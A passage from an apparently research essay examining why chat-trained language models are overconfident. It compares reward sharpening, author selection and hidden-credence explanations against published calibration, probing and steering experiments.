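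With the penalty, the optimum is the starting probability times exp(R/β), the formula from the objective reading. Korbak and colleagues point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the chat model as the posterior. They also show that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence from this posterior, which is how variational inference approximates Bayesian updates.

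The prior in this result is over sequences of tokens, not authors, so the result doesn't show that the model is updating on the news that the assistant is speaking. The developer also decides how strong the "evidence" is by setting β. Halving β squares the factor exp(R/β), which is like counting the same evidence twice. In the earlier example of a 70% answer, the average reward for A only reflected how often A was right, which the base model's probability already reflected. A Bayesian who updated twice on the same fact would become overconfident too.

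Korbak and colleagues also discuss a rule that excludes some texts, such as those with swear words. The remaining texts keep their relative probabilities, so applying the rule is ordinary conditioning and sharpens the distribution only by excluding texts.

One can put authors into the result by writing the starting model as a blend. Let w(a) be the weight of author a, p(y | a) the chance that this author gives answer y, and

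S(a) = Σ p(y | a) × exp(R(y) / β)

where the sum is over answers. S(a) is large for authors whose answers score well. The trained model is then

π(y) ∝ Σ w(a) S(a) × [p(y | a) exp(R(y) / β) / S(a)]

where the sum is over authors. Training does two things here. It multiplies each author's weight by S(a), and it shifts each author's own answers (the part in square brackets) towards higher rewards. If all the authors are sure, their own answers can't shift and the whole effect is selection. If there is only one author, there is nobody to select and the whole effect is a reweighting of answers. The final probabilities are the same either way, so a single question can't show which of the two has happened.

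The difference appears on new questions. Suppose two types of author start with equal weight, and 80% of the first type's replies are the kind that training favours, compared with 60% of the second's. After 20 such replies, the odds are (0.8/0.6)^20, or about 315 to 1, in favour of the first type. That type then dominates on every subject, including those that never came up in training. But if authors of that type are unsure about a new question, even near-total selection doesn't force the probabilities to 0 or 1.

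Marks and colleagues collect evidence that fine-tuning does carry over in this way. In one experiment they cite, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying for example that the United States has 38 states. A shift towards authors from that period would explain this, whereas learning new answers to questions about birds would not.

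Even so, Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is just conditioning. One reason is an experiment in which they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message. The message promised one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and broke off just before the result. One task was a probability puzzle of a kind the model prefers, and the other was a harmful request. The model continued with the side that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. The effect was systematic over 50 variants, while the base model typically gave each side about 50%. Learning that the assistant is helpful is no reason to expect a user's coin to land in the assistant's favour. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may leak into other text. Whatever the cause, the probability has moved towards a preferred outcome, which looks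 more like reweighting outputs than selecting an author.

The Bayesian result is also an idealisation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that it describes the limit of training with an explicit KL penalty. The paper adds that developers can get much the same effect by stopping training early, a case the proof doesn't cover. It treats the result as only suggestive of what happens in practice.

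### Selection against sharpening

Selecting one part of a blend can change which answer comes first. Sharpening the whole blend, as a change of temperature does, can't. Suppose laypeople have 60% of the weight and mostly say A, while experts have 40% and mostly say B:

| | Probability of A | Probability of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laypeople | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Experts | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Base model's blend | 0.56 | 0.44 |
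| Blend after sharpening (power of 2.5) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Experts alone | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If the experts are right, selection makes the model more accurate and more confident, while sharpening makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points in the six current pairs of models, so the top answer must have changed on at least that share of the questions. Sharpening alone can't change the top answer, so something else must have contributed, and selection is one possible cause. However, a single temperature largely corrected one RLHF model's calibration, which points towards sharpening. Both can occur together, with selection changing a few answers and sharpening raising confidence in all of them.

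Stronger evidence against pure sharpening comes from choosing a number, a task with no correct answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares the exact probabilities that 15 pairs of base and chat models give to 30 integers. All 15 chat models were further from uniform than their base models. The base version of Olmo 2 7B was close to uniform, with a probability of 0.045 on its favourite number, where a uniform choice would give 0.033. One chat model put 0.9996 on a single number. Sharpening 0.045 to 0.9996 would require raising the probabilities to a power of at least 36. More importantly, the base model's probabilities don't predict which number the chat model will favour, though sharpening would always favour the base model's first choice.

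This doesn't show that chat training selected one speaker from the base model's blend either. The blend might have included a speaker with a favourite number, but chat training could equally have taught the habit from scratch.

### Questions without a right answer

Opinion surveys provide a similar test on a larger scale. A question such as whether someone approves of a president has no correct answer for a model to be ignorant of, and a model that blends authors should spread its answers roughly as the public does.

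*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) tested language models on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. It found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model trained with human feedback, tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%.

Newer models show the same narrowing. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked chat models to answer opinion questions as particular personas. On more than half of the questions, the same persona gave the same answer every time. The chat models matched human answers less well than their base models did in every family they could compare, and the gap grew with each stage of post-training. Further training on text without instructions did not change the gap, so the cause seems to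 be the kind of training rather than the amount. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) also found that simulated answers clustered heavily on particular options, most of all with Llama 4. Asking the models to consider several viewpoints before answering produced more variety, but mostly within the same general opinion.

*SimBench* (2025) found that base models predicted human answers better when people were divided, and chat models did better when people agreed. This confirms that chat models' answers are narrower, but it doesn't confirm the mixture reading, in which base models blend real opinions. The same pattern would appear even if neither kind of model had any information about how divided people are. A model that always puts 95% on the majority's answer is off by 5 points when people split 90 to 10, and by 45 points when they split evenly.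 A model that always spreads its probability almost evenly is more accurate when people are divided.

Kang and colleagues have better evidence on that point, from ordinary conversation. If a model has learned the distribution of human replies, it should assign a real person's reply about the same probability as one of its own. They tested this on seven pairs of models and five collections of dialogue. The base models came close to this, while the chat models gave their own replies far higher probability than human ones. The chat models were told to simulate the user, while the base models just continued the dialogue, so the prompts may account for some of the difference.

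A chat model's narrow range of opinions fits both the mixture and objective readings, because a model trained for reward should also settle on whichever opinion its raters like best. Its answers under personas are more informative. A short description fits many different people, as Kang and colleagues stress, so a model that speaks as "a retired teacher from Ohio" should still give varied answers. Jang and colleagues found that chat models often don't. If chat training had only raised the assistant's weight among the possible speakers, asking for another speaker should bring the variety back. Either the training also changed how the model answers as any speaker, or the model is still speaking as the assistant, who is playing the part.

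A chat model can still estimate a spread of opinion that its own answers no longer show. When Jang and colleagues asked the same chat models to describe how the answers would be distributed, the error against real survey data was less than half the error from combining the answers of many personas.

A chat model can also learn to produce such a spread again. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 post-trained models to draw random numbers from specified distributions. The models' error on kinds of distribution not used in training fell by a median factor of two to four, and they also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city. Training with ordinary log loss on sampled answers worked about as well as training on the full target distribution. In some models the training harmed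 other abilities, especially arithmetic. The models still answered as assistants, in their usual chat format where they had one. So a single speaker can have a broad answer distribution if that speaker's answers in training were varied.

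## The third reading: chat training hides a credence the model still has

Jang and colleagues found that chat models can describe a spread of opinion that their own answers no longer show. On the hidden-credence reading, something similar happens with facts. The network still carries the information that answer A has a 70% chance of being correct, but it gives A a probability of 0.97 because it is writing as an assistant that sounds surer.

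The third reading requires that a calibrated estimate survive chat training and that some later stage of the network, or the persona, overstate it. The main rival explanation is that chat training changed the estimate itself, so the 0.7 no longer exists anywhere in the model. The objective reading is compatible with either explanation.

A third requirement is that the hidden probability must still affect what the model does. Imagine a shop assistant who is 70% sure that a part will fit a customer's car. The assistant may say flatly that it fits, but will also mention the returns policy and keep the next size up within reach. The 70% counts as a credence because it still affects what the assistant does. If researchers found a 0.7 inside a chat model but it made no difference to the model's behaviour, that would be a much weaker discovery. Most of the experiments so far test whether the probability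 survives chat training, and very few test whether it affects behaviour.

### Repair with a single temperature

Early evidence comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who largely repaired an RLHF model's calibration on three evaluations by setting its temperature to 2.5. If training had raised some estimates and lowered others, one temperature probably wouldn't have worked for all three. An earlier result on gender bias also fits this reading, because RLHF models had bias scores very similar to those of a base model run at a lower temperature. But Kadavath and colleagues call their temperature test a quick experiment, and they warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can undo.

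A temperature adds no information about individual questions, so if the repaired confidences separate easy questions from hard ones, the chat model's own probabilities must already have separated them. But a low ECE after the repair doesn't show this separation, since a model that gives every answer the same confidence can also reach an ECE of zero.

Later work also makes a universal temperature look less likely. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for four chat models on general instruction data, then applied them to multiple-choice exam questions. The ECE fell for Olmo 2 (from 0.11 to 0.06) and Mistral (0.34 to 0.27), but rose for a Llama 3.1 model (0.18 to 0.25) and Vicuna (0.06 to 0.10). Temperatures fitted on exam questions brought all four to 0.06 or below. The mixed results may only mean that long replies and single-letter answers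 need different temperatures.

Temperatures also transfer poorly between sets of questions in the same format. When Tan and colleagues moved temperatures between four sets of open factual questions, the ECE was on average 0.09 worse on a new set than on the original one. This counts less against the reading than it seems to, because a temperature fitted with an answer key corrects any error the base model already had as well as undoing whatever sharpening chat training caused. Tan and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.03 for the Llama 3.1 base model on one of these sets and 0.25 on another, so the two sets would need different temperatures even if chat training had sharpened every answer by the same amount.

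### Using the base model as the answer key

One can avoid this problem by fitting the temperature to the base model instead of to the right answers. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tried giving both models the same unlabelled questions and choosing the temperature that minimised the KL divergence between their probabilities. This made the chat model underconfident.

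Problems arise when the two models prefer different answers. Suppose a question has two options, and the chat model gives B a probability of 0.9 while the base model gives it 0.3. Raising the temperature pushes B down towards 0.5 but never below it, so the closest match is at an infinite temperature. Enough questions like this will push up the fitted temperature and flatten the chat model's confidence on all questions. If the chat model has become more accurate, 0.3 is also the wrong target, because it reflects the base model's ability to assess B.

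The method that Luo and colleagues settled on, DACA, simply drops these questions. When both models give the same answer they are right equally often, so a calibrated base model's confidence is also the right average confidence for the chat model. On MMLU, DACA cut the ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.097 for a temperature fitted to real labels. For Llama 3 70B it fell from 0.129 to 0.078, compared with 0.084 with labels. (These are averages over 57 separate subjects, many of them with fewer than 200 questions, so part of the remaining error is probably noise.)

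One of the paper's own results is evidence that DACA doesn't uncover the estimate the chat model inherited from its base model. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's base model, so Luo and colleagues used base models from other companies. With Gemma 3 12B as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on a set of medical exam questions called MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.070. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B did nearly as well, at 0.080 and 0.078. None of these models could contain a record of what GPT-4o's base model estimated. DACA takes only one number from the reference, which depends mainly on how hard the questions are, and everything else in the corrected confidences comes from GPT-4o's own output.

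The same paper contains better evidence that information survives. It applies DACA to three successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B, again on MedMCQA:

| Training so far | ECE before repair | ECE after repair | Brier score before repair | Brier score after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| + DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

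DPO raised the ECE by 0.10, but after the repair all three versions have nearly the same Brier score, which also depends on discrimination. If DPO had destroyed information about which answers were right, the DPO version's score after the repair should have been worse, unless a gain in accuracy hid the damage.

The objective reading also predicts all of this, since sharpening by reward keeps the answers in the same order and adjusting the temperature undoes most of the sharpening. Temperature repair therefore can't distinguish a model with a hidden estimate from one whose output has become a sharpened version of that estimate.

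### How often the answer itself changes

No temperature can recover the base model's estimate when the chat model has switched to another answer, which happens often. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared many chat models with their base models and found a median disagreement of 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of maths word problems.

Not every disagreement reflects a real change of estimate. If the base model gives A 0.41 and B 0.39, a tiny shift can put B first. To use such cases, SupportCal weights each disputed question by how much probability the base model gives the chat model's answer, relative to the base model's top answer, and by how much other base models support the chat model's answer. On MedMCQA, the average ECE of 12 chat models was 0.319 without repair, 0.067 with DACA and 0.051 with SupportCal. On MathQA, the average for seven models fell from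 0.264 to 0.078 with DACA and 0.057 with SupportCal. Adding disputed questions back without weights gave the best calibration when roughly half were included, and calibration got worse as the share approached the full set. So some disagreements seem to be near-ties, and others are real reversals.

They also worked out when the fit has a finite best temperature. The chat model's logits for a question can be averaged in two ways, with the base model's probabilities as weights or with equal weights. A finite best temperature exists only if the first average exceeds the second over the whole weighted set of questions. This corrects the DACA paper's claim that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat model's answer less than an equal share of the probability. With four options it can be finite, for example if the base model's top answer is a close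 second for the chat model.

One of SupportCal's baselines uses no base model and just averages the chat model's probabilities over different orders of the options. This cut the average ECE on MathQA from 0.264 to 0.075, about as much as DACA did. Averaging can only lower confidence this much if the model is nearly sure of different answers in different orders, so its uncertainty shows up as inconsistency. The model may have no settled estimate for these problems, or it may have one in which several answers are almost tied and their position breaks the tie.

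### Where in the network the two models part

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector called the hidden state. In principle, one can look for the layer at which confidence gets inflated. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*. They applied the model's output matrix to the hidden state after each layer, as if the network ended there, to get probabilities for the answer letters. They then compared the base and chat models' probabilities at each layer using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

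When the two models gave the same answer, they differed little at any layer, but the chat model's final confidence was higher. The paper calls this confidence drift. When they gave different answers, they matched in the early layers and then diverged sharply at a middle layer, which the paper calls process drift.

If chat training only hides the model's estimate, both models should process a question in the same way, and the chat model's confidence should be inflated only at the end. Confidence drift fits this pattern. Process drift looks more like a changed estimate, because the chat model seems to be working towards a different conclusion long before it has to produce one. If this is right, the hidden-credence reading is true of some questions and its rival is true of others.

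The measure makes the contrast look sharper than it is, though. Suppose the base model gives two options 0.7 and 0.3. If the chat model gives them 0.95 and 0.05, which is severe overconfidence, the divergence is only about 0.09. If it gives them 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence is about 0.37. Questions with the same final answer would therefore show small differences even if the overconfidence had built up gradually over many layers. The early layers are also uninformative, because applying the output matrix to them recovers almost nothing about the answer in either model. The split in the middle of the network is a more solid finding, because the two models' predictions could have stayed similar until the last layer.

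Luo and colleagues turned this analysis into a repair method, Dual-Align. Like DACA, it fits one temperature without labels, but it keeps the disputed questions. The more sharply the models split on a question, the less the fit depends on matching final confidences, and the more it depends on matching how the logit of the predicted answer is spread over the later layers. The ECEs on MMLU were:

| Chat model | No repair | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with labels |
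| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

This is a good practical result, but it provides little evidence about hidden estimates. Dual-Align still fits a single temperature, which can't reverse a change of answer, so it only finds a better value for the same parameter that DACA fits.

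The paper's explanation for its success is also shaky. It measures how evenly the answer's logit is spread over the layers by computing an entropy, finds that this entropy is unusually low in an overconfident chat model, and concludes that the chat model commits to an answer too early and then sticks to it. But a logit that stayed equally high from layer to layer would give a high entropy. The entropy is low when one layer's logit far exceeds the others, so very large logits in the last layer would produce both the low entropy and the overconfidence, even if the model didn't commit early.

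### Mapping the chat model's states back to the base model's

BaseCal, by Tan and colleagues, comes closest to reading an estimate out of the chat model itself. One of its two versions, BaseCal-ReEval, gives the chat model's answer to the base model and averages the probabilities the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. The base model does all the estimating, so the result can't show what the chat model has kept.

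BaseCal-Proj works on the chat model's hidden states:

1. Run both models on the same questions, followed by the chat model's answers.
2. Record the final hidden state in each model before every token of the answer.
3. Train a linear map that turns the chat model's states into the base model's, as closely as possible.
4. For a new answer, put the mapped states through the base model's output layer and average the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

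The training never uses the correct answers, and the base model's main layers play no part in the last step. For Llama 3.1 8B the ECEs were:

| Questions | Chat model's own probabilities | Linear map | Base model scoring the answer | Temperature fitted with labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| WebQuestions | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
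| SQuAD | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| MMLU | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The map does almost exactly as well as the base model on every row, so it recovers nearly all of the base model's calibration. It leaves larger errors on the other three sets than on TriviaQA and MMLU, but the base model has the same errors there. On Natural Questions the base model was poorly calibrated to begin with, so the chat model can't be hiding a *calibrated* estimate inherited from it, at least by this measure, which averages over every token and so partly reflects wording.

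Two further results suggest that the map isn't specific to one set of questions or one stage of training. A map trained on one set of questions worked about as well on others, with an average difference of 0.0005 in ECE. The map also worked after every stage of Olmo 2's post-training. On TriviaQA it gave an ECE of 0.058 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.027 after DPO and 0.031 after reinforcement learning, although the calibration of the model's own probabilities got worse at each stage. Tan and colleagues conclude that the information behind calibration "is not entirely lost" in post-training.

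That conclusion seems right, but it is modest. Dividing the final state by 2.5 is a linear map, and if chat training has left the output layer almost unchanged, it amounts to temperature scaling with T = 2.5. A linear map can therefore do anything temperature scaling can, and some of BaseCal-Proj's success may come from rescaling the state in this way. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the map also has about 17 million parameters, enough that it could be learning to predict the base model's state rather than recovering it from within the chat model.

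The results show signs of this. When Tan and colleagues replaced the linear map with a small nonlinear network, the ECE for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA fell from 0.14 to 0.05, below the base model's own 0.11. A faithful copy can't be better calibrated than the original, so the nonlinear map must have departed from the base model in a way that happened to help. The hidden-credence reading needs a measure of how well a map reproduces the base model's confidence question by question, which ECE doesn't provide.

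### What post-training leaves in place

A direct comparison of the two networks gives a similar picture. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B as they judged simple statements, such as whether a given city is in a given country. In one experiment, they computed a truth direction by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. This vector points from "false" towards "true", and a new statement's position along it indicates how the model classifies that statement.

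The base model's direction worked in the chat model almost as well as the chat model's own. It classified six sets of statements with 81% to 99% accuracy, never more than 2.3 percentage points below the chat model's own direction and sometimes above it. When Du and colleagues added the base model's vector to the chat model's hidden state, or subtracted it, the chat model's verdict moved most of the way from "FALSE" to "TRUE" or back. The refusal direction transferred much less well. The chat model refused every harmless request when steered with its own refusal direction, but only 8% of them when steered with the base model's.

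Du and colleagues also moved whole hidden states between the base and chat models. Moving states from the base model into the chat model nearly always had the expected effect, but the reverse often failed. They infer that the base model's representations of facts still work after post-training, and that new ones have developed alongside them.

These results are evidence against the idea that chat training rebuilds a model's representation of what is true. But they come from classifying easy statements as true or false. A direction that separates true statements from false ones doesn't necessarily separate statements the model holds at 70% credence from those it holds at 95%, and a classifier can be very accurate but badly calibrated.

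Du and colleagues looked for the source of the confidence gap in the last layer's entropy neurons. These hardly affect which token ranks first but scale all the logits up or down, much like a temperature. If the model's estimate is intact and the output stage overstates it, these neurons are an obvious candidate for that stage. The base and chat models have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, and Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons can't explain the gap. That conclusion may be too strong, because they compared the neurons' output weights, and a neuron with unchanged weights can still have a different effect if earlier layers activate it more or less strongly.

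Other research did find faulty output stages. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence in Llama and Qwen chat models to a small set of components in the middle and late layers, with at least 80% overlap between datasets. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that gave correct verdicts only 50% of the time. Shifting its decision threshold by one fitted number raised this to 81%, so the model had the information but applied the wrong threshold. Both findings make it more plausible that the output stage overstates confidence, but neither shows that a calibrated estimate underlies the output or that chat training caused the fault.

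### Decodable information and used information

The most striking numbers in favour of a hidden estimate come from probes, which are small models trained to predict something from a network's hidden states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained one on Qwen3 14B, a model that reasons before it answers. The probe learned from 10,000 labelled trivia questions to predict whether an answer would be right, using the model's state just before the answer. On TriviaQA, the probe's ECE was 0.015, while the ECE of the model's stated confidence was 0.178. On another set, where the model's accuracy dropped from 73% to 27%, the probe's ECE was 0.014 and the stated confidence's was 0.529. The probe wasn't trained on the second set, so it can't simply have learned an average accuracy and repeated it.

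This model's hidden states clearly contain good information about whether its answers are right. This doesn't mean the model has a calibrated estimate, for two reasons.

The calibration may come from the probe. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained several types of probe on the internal states of a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. One type was persistently overconfident. Another separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well but was far better calibrated. If the network holds a credence, that credence can't match both probes, and their performance doesn't show which one, if either, it matches. The network contains a signal that rises and falls with accuracy, and training the probe supplies the scale from 0 to 1.

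The signal may also reflect the question rather than the model's answer. A hidden state carries a lot of information about the text that produced it, so a probe could learn that questions about obscure people are hard and questions about capital cities are easy. A map to the base model's states could exploit the same regularities. The DACA result for GPT-4o makes this more plausible, because DACA set GPT-4o's temperature with only unrelated models as a reference. A useful control for BaseCal would be to train a map from the chat model of one family to the base model of another. If the Qwen chat model's states predicted the Llama base model's confidence as well as Llama's own chat states do, the method would be measuring shared facts about difficulty, and the case for an inherited estimate would lose most of its support.

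Even if the control came out well and the map did recover what the base model would have estimated, the chat model might not use that estimate. Training changes weights only where a change improves the loss or the reward, so remnants of the base model's processing could easily persist as traces of an earlier credence, with no effect on the output. The six chat models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested remained worse calibrated than their base models when asked directly for their confidence, which is some reason to doubt that the estimate is freely available to the chat model.

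### Interventions that would show use

A test of whether a model uses some piece of information has to change that information and check whether the model's behaviour changes too. The closest existing experiment is in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which gave Gemma 3 27B questions that it could answer or decline to answer. The researchers computed a steering vector from the difference between the model's hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence trials, then added it to the model's states in varying amounts. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

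The chat version of Gemma 3 27B is one of the models that put almost all their probability on one letter in ordinary multiple-choice tests. It still has an internal variable that governs abstention, as we would expect if the hidden-credence reading were right. But "confidence" here meant the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. A vector built from that contrast may just encode the choice between answering and abstaining, which would be enough to explain why it controls abstention. The accompanying shift of probability from the abstain option to the answers doesn't rule this out, because it reflects the same choice.

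A stronger test would take the direction from the base model's states on ordinary questions with no option to abstain. One could find the direction along which those states vary with the base model's probability for its top answer, then push the chat model's states along it while keeping the chat model's answer the same. If the chat model uses the estimate, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 should make the model hedge more, decline more often when wrong answers are penalised, and look things up more often if it has a search tool, even though the direction wasn't built from any of these behaviours. Random pushes of the same size should have none of these effects. Removing the direction should make the model hedge and decline as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

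Moving states between the two models could test the other half of the reading, that a later stage inflates the estimate. If the base model gives an answer a probability of 0.7 and the chat model gives it 0.97, researchers could copy the base model's state from a middle layer into the chat model. An output of 0.97 would mean that the chat model's later layers inflate the estimate, while a drop to 0.7 would mean that the chat model's own state had already changed by that layer. Du and colleagues found that transfers in this direction nearly always work for true and false statements, so the experiment looks feasible. The reverse transfer, from the chat model into the base model's later layers, would read out a surviving estimate more directly, but it often failed in their tests, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

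## Whether confidence changes with the speaker

A simpler test than experimenting on a model's hidden states is to change only who seems to be speaking, which requires no access to the model's internals. If overconfidence belongs to the assistant persona, a chat model should become less confident when it speaks as someone else or judges someone else's answer. If chat training changed the model's estimates themselves, changing the speaker should make much less difference.

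### The same answer from two speakers

The second half of the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues is the most direct test of this kind. They showed their six chat models an MMLU question together with one of its four options as the answer. In one version the answer stood in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it. In the other it was part of the user's message. Each model judged all four options in both positions, and the researchers asked for its confidence in three ways:

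- P(True) asks whether the answer is correct and takes the probability of the token "true".
- The percentage method asks for a number from 0 to 100.
- The verbal method asks for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers mapped to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

All six models were more confident in the assistant's answer under all three methods. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points. Individual models varied a lot. Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 11 points with P(True) but under 2 with percentages, while Qwen3 30B had gaps of 7 and 35. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users, would have produced the opposite result.

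Only one option can be right, so a model's confidences in the four options should add up to 100%. On average, they totaled 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the assistant gave the answers, and 135% to 243% when the user did. A total of 315% means an average confidence of 79% per option, although only a quarter of the options are right.

Attributing the answer to the user also improved calibration, but mostly by lowering confidence overall. Three quarters of the options in this test are wrong, so any general drop in confidence helps. With percentages, average confidence fell by 0.181 and the ECE by 0.179. With phrases, they fell by 0.268 and 0.261.

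The two versions also differ in wording and format. For percentages and phrases, the prompt refers to "your answer" in the assistant version and "the answer" in the user version. The user version puts the question, the answer and the request for confidence in a single message and doesn't say that the user chose the answer. It would be more accurate to say that the models are more confident in their own answers than in unattributed ones.

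### Why a model might trust its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly infers that it must have been confident in the answer it gave, or it would have given another. They call the effect an ownership bias.

In ordinary use that inference is reasonable. These chat models pick the right option on about 73% of questions, so an option that a model chose has a 73% chance of being right, and each of the other three has a 9% chance on average. But the experiment presents each option in turn as the assistant's answer, including the three the model didn't choose, so the inference is false most of the time. An observer who believed the transcripts and knew nothing about the questions would give each option 73%, for a total of 292%, which is within the range of totals the models produced. The models could see the questions, so they should have done better than this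 observer, but part of their apparent overconfidence may be a sensible response to a misleading transcript.

The forced answers probably don't explain everything. The paper also reports results on school maths problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, using a single answer that it describes as self-generated. The average gaps were smaller but still between 8 and 20 points, and calibration was again worse when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

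### Answers the model really gave

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, avoided forced answers in their main experiment. They asked the chat model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city, then asked for a final answer with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In some trials they also gave it advice attributed to a fictitious second language model.

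Showing the model its own first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21. When it got no advice, it never changed its answer if it could see the first one, and its average confidence was almost exactly the same as the first time if it couldn't.

In another experiment, the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size. The effect disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33% of trials when it was visible and 31% when it was hidden. The visible text was an answer to the same question in both experiments, so the attribution must matter.

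Simple copying can't be the whole cause either. The researchers gave the model a very easy task, saying which of two numbers was even, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed this planted answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% for its real answers.

But confidence in this study means the probability of the answer letter, which on the objective reading measures a choice. A model trained to be consistent would repeat its earlier answer more reliably without having a higher credence in it. That would also explain why the effect vanished when the answer came from another model, since being consistent doesn't require repeating another model's answer. To distinguish consistency from higher credence, one would have to test whether a model that has seen its own answer also takes larger risks on it, for example when wrong answers are penalized.

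The model also erred in the other direction. When the invented adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, it lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. When the adviser agreed, its confidence changed by roughly the right amount. A model that reported a stable credence and updated it sensibly wouldn't behave like this.

Whether a model is judging its own answer seems to matter less when the full chain of reasoning is in view. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) asked models to judge their answers immediately after generating them. The models accepted answers at rates similar to when they acted as outside judges with the reasoning in view. Hiding the reasoning changed the verdicts much more than switching between these two roles did.

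### How much of the loss a change of speaker repairs

If the chat format caused the overconfidence, taking the format away should restore the base model's calibration. For letter probabilities it doesn't, because most of the increase in ECE remains without the chat template. The same is true when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ask the models for their confidence:

| Method | Base model | Chat model, no template | Chat model, assistant's answer | Chat model, user's answer |
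| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

These ECEs are averages over all four options. Moving the answer to the user's message closes about half of the gap between the chat and base models for P(True) and most of it for percentages. For phrases, it makes the chat models better calibrated than the base models. But the base models' percentages and phrases were very poorly calibrated, so a chat model can match them and still be poorly calibrated.

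P(True) is the more informative row because the base models do well on it. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE falls from 0.11 to 0.02 when the user gives the answer, slightly below the base model's 0.03. The hidden-credence reading predicts this, since a good estimate should reappear once the assistant is no longer judging its own answer. But for Gemma 3 4B, the ECE falls only from 0.65 to 0.40, compared with 0.02 for the base model, so most of that model's miscalibration does not depend on who gives the answer.

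Brier scores also suggest that Llama 3.1 70B is a favourable case. With P(True), the base models average 0.163, while the chat models average 0.297 for the assistant's answers and 0.208 for the user's. A model that gave every option a confidence of 25% would score 0.188, so even on the user's answers the chat models do worse on average than this constant.

### When stated confidence looks better than token probabilities

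These results seem to contradict a well-known earlier finding. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five chat models of the time on open questions about trivia, science and common misconceptions. They compared stated percentages with the models' own answer probabilities, which they estimated by sampling ten answers and taking the share of the most common one. The stated percentages were usually better calibrated, especially if the model first had to list several guesses:

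| Model | Questions | Share of samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ (science) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1 | SciQ (science) | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
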